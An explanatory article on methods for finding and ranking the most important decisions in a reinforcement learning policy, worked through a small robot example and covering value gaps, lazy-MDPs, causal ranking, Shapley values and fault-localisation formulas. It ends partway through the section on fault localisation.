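# Finding and summarising the decisions that matter most in a reinforcement learning policy

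## What a policy is and what a summary of its decisions is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation and takes an action, which leads to a numerical reward and a new situation. Training repeats this loop many times and adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward. Such agents have beaten professional players at complicated games and learned to control robots.

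Training usually produces a large neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights how the agent will behave. People can watch the agent act, but this is slow because a single run can contain thousands of decisions, and in many of them a different action would have led to the same result. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick out the decisions that matter and show a person a short selection of them, though they define "matter" in different ways.

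### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward once the agent has taken an action in a state. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the rule as a function $p$:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\, R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\, A_t=a\}$$

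"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on how the state is described. For example, if a ball's speed affects what happens next, a single still picture of the ball is not a full state.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. In general it gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every action. A deterministic policy names one action per state, $\pi(s) = a$, and the pair $(s, \pi(s))$ is then a decision. One run of the agent, also called an episode or execution, leaves behind a trajectory:

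$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \ldots$$

The return is the total reward from some point in the run onward:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If every run ends, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards. In one of the chapter's exercises, a maze robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. It shows no improvement at escaping because a slow escape gets the same return as a quick one.

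Two kinds of value build on the return. The state value is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows its policy from there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent first takes some given action, which need not be the policy's own, and follows the policy after that:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\, A_t = a\,]$$

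For a deterministic policy, the value of a state equals the value of the action the policy chooses there, $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s, \pi(s))$, as Topin and Veloso's *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The other action values give the expected return if the agent took a different action for one step and then followed its policy again.

In practice these numbers are estimates. Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the widely used Q-learning algorithm approximates the action values of the best possible policy. These may differ from $Q^\pi$ unless the trained policy is itself optimal. Topin and Veloso write that a trained agent generally comes with a value function, but Yu, Guo and colleagues object in *AIRS*, a paper on agents for security tasks, that developers sometimes release the policy without one. An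 outsider can then run the agent many times and average the returns that follow each state. But such runs contain no data on actions the policy never takes, so someone has to make the agent take those actions to estimate their values.

### A robot with four decisions

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A robot passes through states A, B and C in that order on its way to a goal. From C it reaches the goal with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it meets a blocked door instead, which is state D. In every state it can go left, straight or right:

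- At A, every action leads on to B.
- At B, straight and right lead on to C, and left ends the run.
- At C, only right leads on, and the other two actions end the run.
- At D, only left reaches the goal, and the other two actions end the run.

The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with no discount. The robot's policy is to go straight at A and B, right at C, and left at D. It always reaches the goal. Nine runs in ten go A, B, C, goal, and the rest go A, B, C, D, goal.

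Without a discount, an action value is the reward for the step plus the expected sum of later rewards. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this form for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The table is easiest to fill in backwards. At D, left earns 1 and the other actions earn 0, so the state value of D under this policy is 1. At C, going right earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1$. At B, straight and right both lead to C, which is worth 1, and at A all three actions lead to B, which is also worth 1.

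| State | Left | Straight | Right | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | straight |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | straight |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | right |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | left |

No policy can earn more than 1 here, so this one is optimal and the two readings of the Q-value agree. The state values are 1 in all four states, so they don't show how the decisions differ. Any difference between A and C is in the columns for actions that the robot does not take.

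The entries also depend on what the policy does later. If the robot went straight at D, the value of going right at C would drop to 0.9, and so would every 1 in the rows for A and B, although nothing about those three states had changed.

### Which features, or which steps

A common way to explain an agent is to take a single decision and look for the features of the state that led to it. Saulières surveyed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted 54 that do this. Only 13 explain a sequence of decisions, and four of those identify the elements of a run that contributed most to its result.

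When the state is an image, a feature-level explanation usually takes the form of a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that marks the regions on which the action depends most. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, built theirs by disturbing the picture. They blurred a small patch of a video-game frame, fed the altered frame to the network and measured how far the network's raw action scores moved:

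$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ stands for the action scores, $I_{1:t}$ for the frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the last one blurred around pixel $(i,j)$. Repeating the measurement across the frame gives the map.

Such a map shows what the action scores respond to, but not whether the choice of action matters. In one example from Greydanus and colleagues, an agent for the table-tennis game Pong won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. Once the agent had played that shot, the map centred entirely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the paddles' positions had become irrelevant because neither paddle could alter the outcome any more. The agent's choice of action no longer made any difference, so a viewer would be wrong to read the bright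 spot on the map as a sign that the moment was decisive.

Researchers have questioned how well saliency maps serve even their own purpose. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such gaps. When they mirrored the wall, the highlight did not move with the gap. They also collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for three of them. Studies still seem to rely on limited evidence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the typical study as a visual inspection of a few state-action pairs from one agent.

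Still, feature-level explanations can reveal that an agent acts well for the wrong reasons, which no ranking of steps will. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on frames with an expert's most likely move encoded in the pixels at the top, and report that saliency maps helped non-experts notice agents that scored well for such reasons. The numbers in the robot's table would be the same whether it turned left at D because of the blocked door or because of a poster on the wall.

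A step-level explanation takes a whole run and looks for the decisions on which its result depended. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues define the task as marking the $K$ time steps in each episode that contributed most to the final reward, given the episode's states, actions and final reward. They argue that feature-level methods are little help in troubleshooting an agent that fails its task. *StateMask*, a later method for finding the states most critical to the final reward, is motivated by the same problem. In the robot example, a perfect account of why the robot goes straight at A would not reveal that left and right would have done just as well.

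The same problem also arises with agents that run on language models. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) observes that a single reward at the end of a task does not show what each step contributed. It proposes stopping after each step, letting the agent finish the task several times from that point, and averaging the final rewards. This estimates the value of each state along the run. The method should work well where the agent's expected reward rises and falls during the task. For the robot, the average would be 1 after every step because the policy always succeeds, so the method could not distinguish the decisions that matter from those that don't.

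Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call an explanation local if it concerns the decision in a specific state and global if it gives a view of the whole policy. Saulières adds a level between the two, the single run. This distinction is separate from the one between features and steps, since one can rank the steps of a single run or all the states a policy might meet. Yu and colleagues argue that explanations drawn from many runs are too generic for debugging a single one, because what matters across the runs may not explain why a particular one succeeded or failed. The decision at D, for example, explains nothing about nine of the robot's ten runs, because the robot never reaches D in them. A summary of the whole policy would still need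 to include D, because the decision there is the only thing the robot has learned about blocked doors.

### Three questions about the same decisions

The literature uses "important" and "critical" loosely. Gross and Spieker define a critical state as one in which the choice of action has a large impact on the rewards of the episode. Saulières found eight works that summarise an agent by its critical states, and reports that their definitions vary. Some of them mean the states that most affected the agent's training. Much of the confusion goes away once one specifies who wants to know which states matter, and for what purpose.

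A developer wants to know which decisions across the whole policy produce the return. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) suspect that trained policies are often needlessly complex. They conjecture that only a small subset of the decisions in a run adds anything over a simple default action, such as repeating the previous one. If they are right, a developer could concentrate on that subset and replace the rest. Judging a decision always means comparing it with an alternative. At A, any action would do. At B, the answer depends on the replacement, because right would do as well as straight, while left would end the run. The answer also depends on what counts as success, which Pouget and colleagues leave to the user, who might ask for a run that reaches its destination or one that collects more than a certain reward. They then rank the decisions using a technique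 for locating bugs in software.

An investigator starts from a run that went wrong and wants to know which decision caused the failure. The robot as described never fails, but a copy that goes straight at D fails in one run out of ten. In each failed run, its actions are straight, straight, right, straight. The error is at D. The failure would not have happened without the decision at C, which took the robot to the blocked door, but right was the only action at C that could have reached the goal, so blaming C would be a mistake. A developer who ranked the copy's decisions by what they contribute over all runs might well put D near the bottom, since few runs reach it, even though D accounts for every failure. Yu and colleagues make a related point about value functions, which capture the average expected reward rather than the reward a given episode ended with.

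A user, finally, wants to know what the agent is like, usually before relying on it. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, name the occasions: choosing between several agents, working alongside one, or deciding how much autonomy to grant it. They contrast this with explaining a decision after the fact. Given an agent that recommends medical treatments, an explanation of one decision would give the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary would show a range of patients and the treatment that the agent would choose for each. Formally, a summary is a set of $k$ state-action pairs,

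$$T = \langle \langle s_1, a_1 \rangle, \ldots, \langle s_k, a_k \rangle \rangle$$

where $k$ is either a fixed budget or the smallest number that still gives some guarantee, such as coverage of the states the agent can meet.

The pairs that belong in $T$ depend on the user as well as the agent. Amir and colleagues expect a good summary to suit the user's purpose and to include context, such as how likely each state is. Someone who already assumes that robots go straight along corridors learns nothing from seeing A and B, but a user choosing a robot for a building full of blocked doors will want to see D first, even if it rarely came up in testing. An early method by Amir and a co-author nevertheless picks states by the gap between the best and the worst action value. This gap measures what is at stake in a decision much more than what a viewer would learn from it. Only experiments with people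 can show whether the method serves viewers anyway.

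## Measuring importance by changing one decision

A direct test of whether a decision matters is to replace it with another action, leave the rest of the policy unchanged and see how far the return falls. Several measures use this idea, but they differ in which action they substitute and in whether they count the loss from the state where the decision is made or from the start of the run. For the robot with four decisions, these two choices alone produce five different rankings.

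### Best action against worst

The best-known measure comes from research on agents that teach other agents. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent watch a beginner learn and let it suggest an action only a fixed number of times. They reasoned that advice would do the most good at tense moments, when one move can win the game and another can lose it. To find those moments they used the value gap:

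$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every action is worth the same, the gap between their values is zero and advice would make no difference. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to estimate a learner's confidence. They computed it from the teacher's fully learned values instead, which they thought made it a better guide to importance. In Pac-Man, the gap peaked occasionally during a game. It also rose and fell in Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, even though no single move wins or loses.

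*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the same formula to choose clips of an agent for people to watch, but with that agent's own values. The paper's example of an important decision is whether to leave a highway, because missing the exit can cause a long delay, but a turn in a city matters little if the next turn gets the driver there at about the same time.

For the robot, the value gap is 0 at A and 1 at B, C and D. The score for A is clearly right. The equal scores for B and C are more doubtful, since two of the three actions work at B and only one works at C. B scores 1 only because going left ends the run, and even a half-competent robot would avoid that action. The value gap measures how much worse the worst action is than the best, however unlikely the robot is to choose the worst one.

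Subtracting the second-best action value instead of the worst gives the "action gap", which is 0 at A and B and 1 at C and D. This fixes the problem at B. But if the robot had two nearly identical ways of going right at C, the gap there would drop to about 0, even though every action except those two would still end the run.

The value gap also tends to grow as the agent gets close to a reward. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computed this gap for a Pac-Man agent whose task was to eat, and in the important states, Pac-Man was right next to the food. The paper accepts that such states can give viewers an idea of what the policy does, but argues that they are not necessarily worth aiming for.

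Discounting can produce the same pattern even when nothing special happens near the reward. Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of 1 at the end, with a discount rate of 0.99. A step in the wrong direction delays the reward by two steps, one out and one back. If the right action leaves the agent 50 steps from the reward, the gap between the two actions' values is $0.99^{50} - 0.99^{52} \approx 0.012$. If the right action leaves it 5 steps away, the gap is about 0.019, over 50% higher for the same mistake.

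### Best action against an average one

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to show people the states in which a robot's choice really matters, so that they could decide when to rely on it. They described these as states in which acting randomly is much worse than acting optimally, and turned this into a threshold rule:

$$C_\pi = \{\, s \mid \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar Q^\pi(s) > t \,\}$$

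Here $\bar Q^\pi(s)$ is the unweighted average of the values of all actions in the state, and $t$ is a threshold that the user sets. The robot's scores are 0 at A, 1/3 at B and 2/3 at C and D. This score seems to describe B more fairly, since a robot acting at random there would fail one time in three. With a threshold of 0.5, only C and D are critical; with 0.3, B is too. The definition gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

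Huang and colleagues also gave a version that needs no action values. It calls a state critical if the policy's choice there has low entropy, which means that the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions:

$$C_\pi = \{\, s \mid \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) < t \,\}, \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This fails for the current robot, which always goes straight at A. The entropy there is zero, so A looks just as critical as C. To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues trained their agents with a method that rewards randomness as well as return. This encourages an agent to act randomly where doing so lowers its return only slightly. If the bonus for randomness is small, a robot trained this way would choose evenly among all three actions at A and between straight and right at B, and would almost always take the one good action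 at C and D. The entropies would be about 1.10, 0.69, 0 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 would again pick out C and D.

Even with such training, Huang and colleagues found the value-based rule more reliable. A policy can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. Their example is action clipping. If a simulator reduces every steering command above some limit to that limit, a policy can spread its choices over commands above the limit. Its high entropy then suggests that it has no strong preference, even though it always steers as hard as it can.

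Other researchers measure importance by the scores that a policy network gives to its actions. Gross and Spieker describe a rule that counts a state as critical if the highest score exceeds the lowest by more than a threshold. If the network outputs action values, this difference is the value gap. But many policy networks output only preferences, and a strong preference, like the robot's for going straight at A, doesn't necessarily mean that the choice matters much.

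### Best action against a default policy

A uniform average treats every action as an equally natural alternative. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, let the user choose the alternative by naming a default policy $\bar\pi$, which can be anything from random play to a hand-written controller. They then train a new agent that has one extra action, the "lazy" action, which hands the choice over to the default policy for one step. Every time the agent chooses for itself, it pays a penalty $\eta$. It should therefore take control only where its own best action beats the default by more than the penalty. They call this difference the lazy gap:

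$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}[\,Q(s,a)\,], \qquad \text{take control if } G(s) > \eta$$

With a uniformly random default and no penalty, the lazy gap is the same as the value-based score of Huang and colleagues. With a penalty the numbers shift, because the values now include the cost of taking control later in the run. Suppose the robot has a random default and pays $\eta = 0.3$:

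- At D, left is worth 1 more than the alternatives, so the gap is 2/3 and the robot takes control. D is then worth $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$.
- At C, going right leads to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97$. The gap is two thirds of this, about 0.65, so the robot takes control again and C is worth $0.97 - 0.3 = 0.67$.
- At B, the gap is a third of 0.67, about 0.22. This is less than the penalty, so the robot leaves B to chance and accepts that one run in three will end there.
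- At A, the gap is 0.

With a penalty of 0.1, the robot would also take control at B. Gradually raising the penalty therefore ranks the states by importance. Jacq and colleagues did this in Key-Door-Treasure, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. As the penalty rose, the agent gave up control almost everywhere except in the passages between rooms and near the treasure.

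They also compared three measures in that world. The lazy gap highlighted the states in which the agent picks up the key, passes through a doorway or reaches the treasure. The action gap weighted every state along the best path about equally, and the gap between the best and worst actions depended mostly on closeness to the reward. They made the comparison by eye in one small environment, but the last result is what one would expect from discounting.

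The choice of default policy affects what one can conclude about a state's importance. Jacq and colleagues argue that if the agent leaves control to a random default, the state is probably unimportant, since even random actions do no harm there. A state is probably important if the agent accepts the penalty for taking control from a default that is already close to optimal, because even an occasional mistake there would do too much harm. In their bridge-crossing example, the default was optimal on land and random on slippery bridges, and the lazy gap was zero everywhere except on the bridges. A random default would presumably have given some importance to the steps on the river banks too.

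On several Atari games, agents that acted randomly by default did well while rarely taking control. In Gravitar they reached almost the full score of a standard agent while making less than 10% of the decisions, and in Zaxxon they reached 80% of the score while making less than 30%. This fits the conjecture by Pouget and colleagues that only a few decisions in a run add much. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because training rewarded these agents for playing in a way that made few decisions matter. To study an existing policy, one would have to put that policy's own action values into the formula.

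Another natural default is to repeat the previous action, which agents can often do without much harm. The agents in *TempoRL* (2021) learn both which action to take and how many steps to repeat it. On a grid with a cliff, an agent that could skip at most seven steps ahead made a new choice at the start, after clearing the cliff, once on the way across and once to go down to the goal. But Jacq and colleagues object that such an agent never gives up control, since it chose the action it is repeating. A long repeat shows that the agent did not need a new action, but not that any action would have worked.

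### Counting the loss from the start of the run

All the gaps so far treat a state as if the agent were already in it. The robot reaches D in only one run out of ten, yet D scores as high as C. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, measure the loss from the initial state $s_0$ instead, so that rare states count for less. They compare the expected return when the agent takes its own action at one time step with the expected return when it takes a random action there:

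$$C(s,a) = V_{\pi,a}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{rand}}}\big[\,V_{\pi,a'}(s_0)\,\big]$$

The subscript in $V_{\pi,a}$ means that the agent follows its policy throughout, except that it takes action $a$ at the step in question. If there is no discount and a run visits each state at most once, this becomes

$$C(s,\pi(s)) = \Pr(\text{reach } s) \times \big( Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - \bar Q^\pi(s) \big)$$

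Here $\bar Q^\pi(s)$ is again the average over all the actions. At D this gives $0.1 \times 2/3 \approx 0.067$. The same formula can use a different default, such as repeating the previous action. The robot then loses nothing at B, because its previous action was to go straight, which is also the correct action at B. At C, going straight again ends the run. At D, the previous action was to go right, and repeating it also ends the run, but only one run in ten reaches D.

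| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus second best | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus uniform average | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Causal effect, random action | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.067 |
| Causal effect, previous action repeated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All the measures give A no importance and none ranks any state above C, but they differ on B and D. With a random replacement, B matters five times as much as D, whereas with a repeated action, D matters and B does not. A developer can safely ignore B when designing a simpler controller that keeps going in the same direction, but not when guarding against a sensor fault that scrambles the robot's commands.

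Weighting by frequency suits a developer who cares about average performance better than a safety inspector looking for rare emergencies. The simplest solution is probably to report the probability of reaching a state and the loss within it separately, since a reader can multiply them but cannot recover them from the product.

Unlike the gaps, the causal effect also depends on what the policy does. The faulty copy of the robot that goes straight at D has the same three gaps as the original, because the actions at D are worth the same. But a random action at D would do better than the copy's choice, so the causal effect is negative, about −0.033. A negative score shows that a decision hurts the agent, while a gap shows only that the agent could choose badly in that state.

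McNamee and Chockler tested their ranking in twenty MiniGrid environments, small grid worlds in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into lava. They kept the policy's own actions in the top-ranked states, used random actions elsewhere and measured how much of the original reward remained. The causal ranking did about as well as one based on spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL), the bug-finding technique that Pouget and colleagues had used. McNamee and Chockler acknowledge that there was no overall gain, but defend their method as more direct and easier to interpret. This seems reasonable, because a score of 0.067 means that the robot would lose 0.067 of its expected reward by taking a random action at D, and one can check that by running the policy with that change.

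Such checks can take a lot of computation. In a thousand runs from the start, the robot would reach D about a hundred times, and the other nine hundred runs would add only noise to the comparison. If the simulator can start a run at D, it takes much less computation to measure the loss there and multiply it by the fraction of runs that reach D.

### Scoring whole runs

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, use the value gap to rank entire runs. They worry that a large gap does not show how strongly the agent is committed to reaching its goal. They therefore multiply the gap, $I(s)$, by a second term, $R(s,a)$, and average the product over the $n$ decisions in a run $\tau$:

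$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(s_t)\, R(s_t,a_t)$$

They tried several versions of $R$, including one based on the policy's entropy, and preferred one meant to measure closeness to the goal, $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$. If we give the goal a value of 1, every state in the robot example has a value of 1, so this term is always 1. The usual run through A, B and C then scores 2/3, and the rare run that also passes through D scores 3/4.

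Clifford F and colleagues tested both measures on good and bad runs from all stages of an agent's training. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five runs ranked highest by the plain value gap averaged 117 points and all hit the limit of 1,000 steps. The top five with the goal term averaged 207 points and 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm quickly, the difference was tiny, 68.8 steps against 70.0. The researchers then took the best run under each measure and forced a different action at each state in turn. For the run chosen with the goal term, every change lowered the reward in LunarLander and every change lengthened the run in Acrobot. In both games, some changes improved the run chosen with the plain gap.

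The LunarLander result is large, but it shows that the score can find good runs, which is a different task from finding important decisions. Sorting runs by reward would also find the good ones. There is also some reason to doubt the explanation based on closeness to the goal. In LunarLander, a version that rescaled the same state values to run from 0 to 1 did hardly better than the plain gap, so the exact scaling seems to matter a lot. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point at each step, which makes the values negative, so the ratio, taken literally, is larger far from the goal than close to it. Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that ranking offers less insight once an agent is fully trained, because most of its runs are about equally good. They suggest looking for the few critical states within one run instead.

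### Wrong values, missing values and too many actions

These measures depend on the accuracy of the action values they use, except for the causal effect, which can be estimated by running the agent. Amir and Amir point out that a weak agent may fail to identify states that people would consider important. If the robot had rarely encountered a blocked door in training, it might assign all three actions at D a value of 0.3, and the gap there would be 0. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that the result does not depend on the agent under study. Torrey and Taylor's use of a fully trained teacher works similarly, but it requires already having a better agent.

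Huang and colleagues would see the missing state as useful information. In their approach, people compare the states the policy treats as critical with the ones they consider critical themselves. If a self-driving car's list of critical states contains no pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, the passenger learns when to take over. This is a good argument for using the agent's own values when the viewer knows the task well, but a viewer who has never thought about blocked doors won't notice that D is absent.

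Random errors tend to inflate the value gap, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose three actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. The gap will then average about 1.7 standard deviations of that error, and with ten actions about 3.1. An unimportant state can therefore look important because the agent has many actions available there. Subtracting the average estimate instead of the lowest reduces this bias somewhat, since errors in the average partly cancel, but the maximum is still biased upward.

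Large action sets inflate the gap even when the values are exact, because adding an action can widen the difference between best and worst but never narrow it. If the robot gained a fourth action at A that sent it down the stairs, A's score would jump from 0 to 1, although the robot's situation would hardly have changed. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, noting that an agent with many possible actions will never consider the worst one, and propose looking at the variance of the action values or at regret. Using the average instead of the worst value reduces the problem, as A would score only 1/4, but doesn't remove it. If B had eight ways of crashing instead of one, its score would rise from 1/3 to 4/5. A fixed default, such as repeating the previous action, avoids the problem because the number of other actions doesn't affect it.

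If an agent has state values but no action values, and a simulator is available, one can try each action for a single step and add the reward to the value of the next state. Huang and colleagues mention this option, and *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* used it for Pac-Man. When there are no values of either kind, the usual substitute is the policy's entropy. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses entropy for this reason and aims to favour states with high negative entropy. However, its printed formula is ordinary entropy, which is highest where the policy is most undecided, so anyone who copies it should check the sign.

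A final difficulty is that the agent returns to its policy on the step after the changed action, and a competent agent will often undo the damage. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports this problem in side-by-side comparisons of what an agent did and what would have happened otherwise. In states chosen by differences in action value, the agents had a strong incentive to return to their original path after a single changed action, so the two paths were almost identical and the comparisons showed little. This problem does not appear in the robot example because every mistake there ends the run.

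### When two decisions can stand in for each other

Suppose a second robot passes two cupboards, X and Y, on its way to a locked door. Each cupboard contains a key that opens the door, and the robot's policy is to take both. If it skips one key, it can still use the other. Changing either decision alone therefore doesn't worsen the outcome, so both decisions score 0 on every measure above, even though the robot would always fail if it skipped both keys.

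McNamee and Chockler take their notion of cause from Hume and Lewis, for whom one event is a cause of a later one if the later one would not have happened without it. By this test, neither key was a cause of the robot getting through the door. Taking the key at Y would matter in a state where the robot had no key, but the robot always arrives at Y with one, so that state never appears in its runs. McNamee and Chockler leave combinations of decisions to future work.

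Shapley values offer a way to handle combinations. They come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. One considers every order in which the players could join, notes how much each player adds on joining, and averages over the orders. For a set of players $F$ and a function $v(C)$ that gives the result for any group $C$, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[\,v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\,\big]$$

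To apply this to decisions, let $v(C)$ be the expected return when the agent follows its policy for the decisions in $C$ and takes the default action for the rest. In the two-key example, the default is to walk past the cupboard. The first key added to $C$ raises the return from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each key comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

Now suppose the door has two locks and needs both keys. The key that comes first adds nothing, and the one that comes second raises the return from 0 to 1. Each key again gets 1/2.

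| | Either key is enough | Both keys are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Return with neither key | 0 | 0 |
| Return with one key | 1 | 0 |
| Return with both keys | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from skipping one key | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each key | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley values find the decisions that the one-at-a-time test misses, but unlike that test, they cannot distinguish a spare key from an indispensable one. It makes sense to compute both measures, or to calculate the interaction between the two decisions directly, which is the return with both keys, minus the returns with each key alone, plus the return with neither. The interaction is −1 when either key is enough and +1 when both are needed.

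For the first robot, with random actions as the default, the Shapley values are 0 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.54 for C and 0.04 for D. They add up to 0.79, the difference between the robot's return of 1 and the 0.21 it would get by acting randomly throughout. The causal effects add up to 1.07, which is more than this difference, because failing at B and failing at C can each ruin the same run. Both measures rank the four decisions in the same order, so the extra work of computing Shapley values changes little here.

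Most research on Shapley values in reinforcement learning has measured the importance of something other than decisions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) treat the features of a state, such as the agent's coordinates on a grid, as the players. They criticise earlier work for applying Shapley values to an agent's value estimates without asking how the agent would behave if it lacked a feature. This warning still applies when their idea is extended to decisions.

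Their example is a small grid in which going north is always best. In one state, the agent can expect a return of 8. Without either coordinate, its value function would predict 8.5, the average over the four possible states, and adding the vertical coordinate would lower the prediction to 8. That coordinate therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north and get a return of 8 with or without the coordinate, so the coordinate contributes nothing to its performance. Beechey and colleagues conclude that one has to measure the return the agent would actually get with the feature removed. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the approach to explain an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions within one framework.

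The original action values are calculated as if the policy makes all later choices, so they are not enough when two or more decisions change together. Measuring the combined effect requires running the agent for each combination of decisions, or at least for a sample of them. Four decisions have 16 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A standard shortcut is to draw combinations at random and average the gains, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers approximations of this general kind. But in a long task, most random combinations leave the agent acting at random for much of the run, so it may rarely get far enough for its later decisions to matter.

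### Resampling a model's reasoning

The same kind of test works on language models that reason in writing before they answer. The text so far is the state, and the next sentence is the action. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from a chosen point. They compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. The most influential sentences were typically those in which the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

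The default policy here is the model itself, so the replacement is something the model might well have written. This avoids absurd alternatives, such as the robot's left turn at B. The replacement must differ in meaning because the model can write the same sentence again. Suppose a model writes a certain sentence 80% of the time, and answers correctly in 90% of cases when it does and 50% when it doesn't. Comparing the sentence with its real alternatives gives a difference of 40 percentage points. Comparing it with all the resampled continuations gives only 8, because most of them contain the same sentence. For a robot that always acts in the same way, the second comparison would give 0 for every decision, including the one at C.

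Redundancy is a problem here too. A model that skips a step can take it a few sentences later, much as the game-playing agents went back to their original path. The step then gets a low score even if the model needed it to find the answer.

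## Ranking decisions with statistical fault localisation

Changing one decision at a time misses decisions that can substitute for each other, and testing every combination takes far too many runs. Pouget and colleagues instead run the agent many times, replace a different random selection of its decisions with a default action in each run, and check which replacements coincide with failure most often. They do this with formulas that programmers already used to find bugs.

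### Locating a bug by counting tests

Spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL) starts with a program that fails some of its tests. The "spectrum" is a record of which parts of the program ran during each test. A part is suspicious if failing tests often run it and passing tests rarely do.

*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a program that calculates a fee. One line multiplies an amount by 0.20 instead of 0.10, and two of five tests fail. Only the two failing tests run the faulty line. They also run the condition just above it, but so does one of the three passing tests. All five tests run the first line of the calculation.

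SBFL turns such a record into four counts for each program part. Two of them, $a_{ef}$ and $a_{ep}$, are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the part. The other two, $a_{nf}$ and $a_{np}$, are the numbers of failing and passing tests that don't. Many formulas combine these counts into a score, and Pouget and colleagues use four of them:

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}$$

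$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}$$

$$\text{Zoltar} = \frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}+a_{ep}+\dfrac{10000\,a_{nf}\,a_{ep}}{a_{ef}}}$$

$$\text{Wong-II} = a_{ef}-a_{ep}$$

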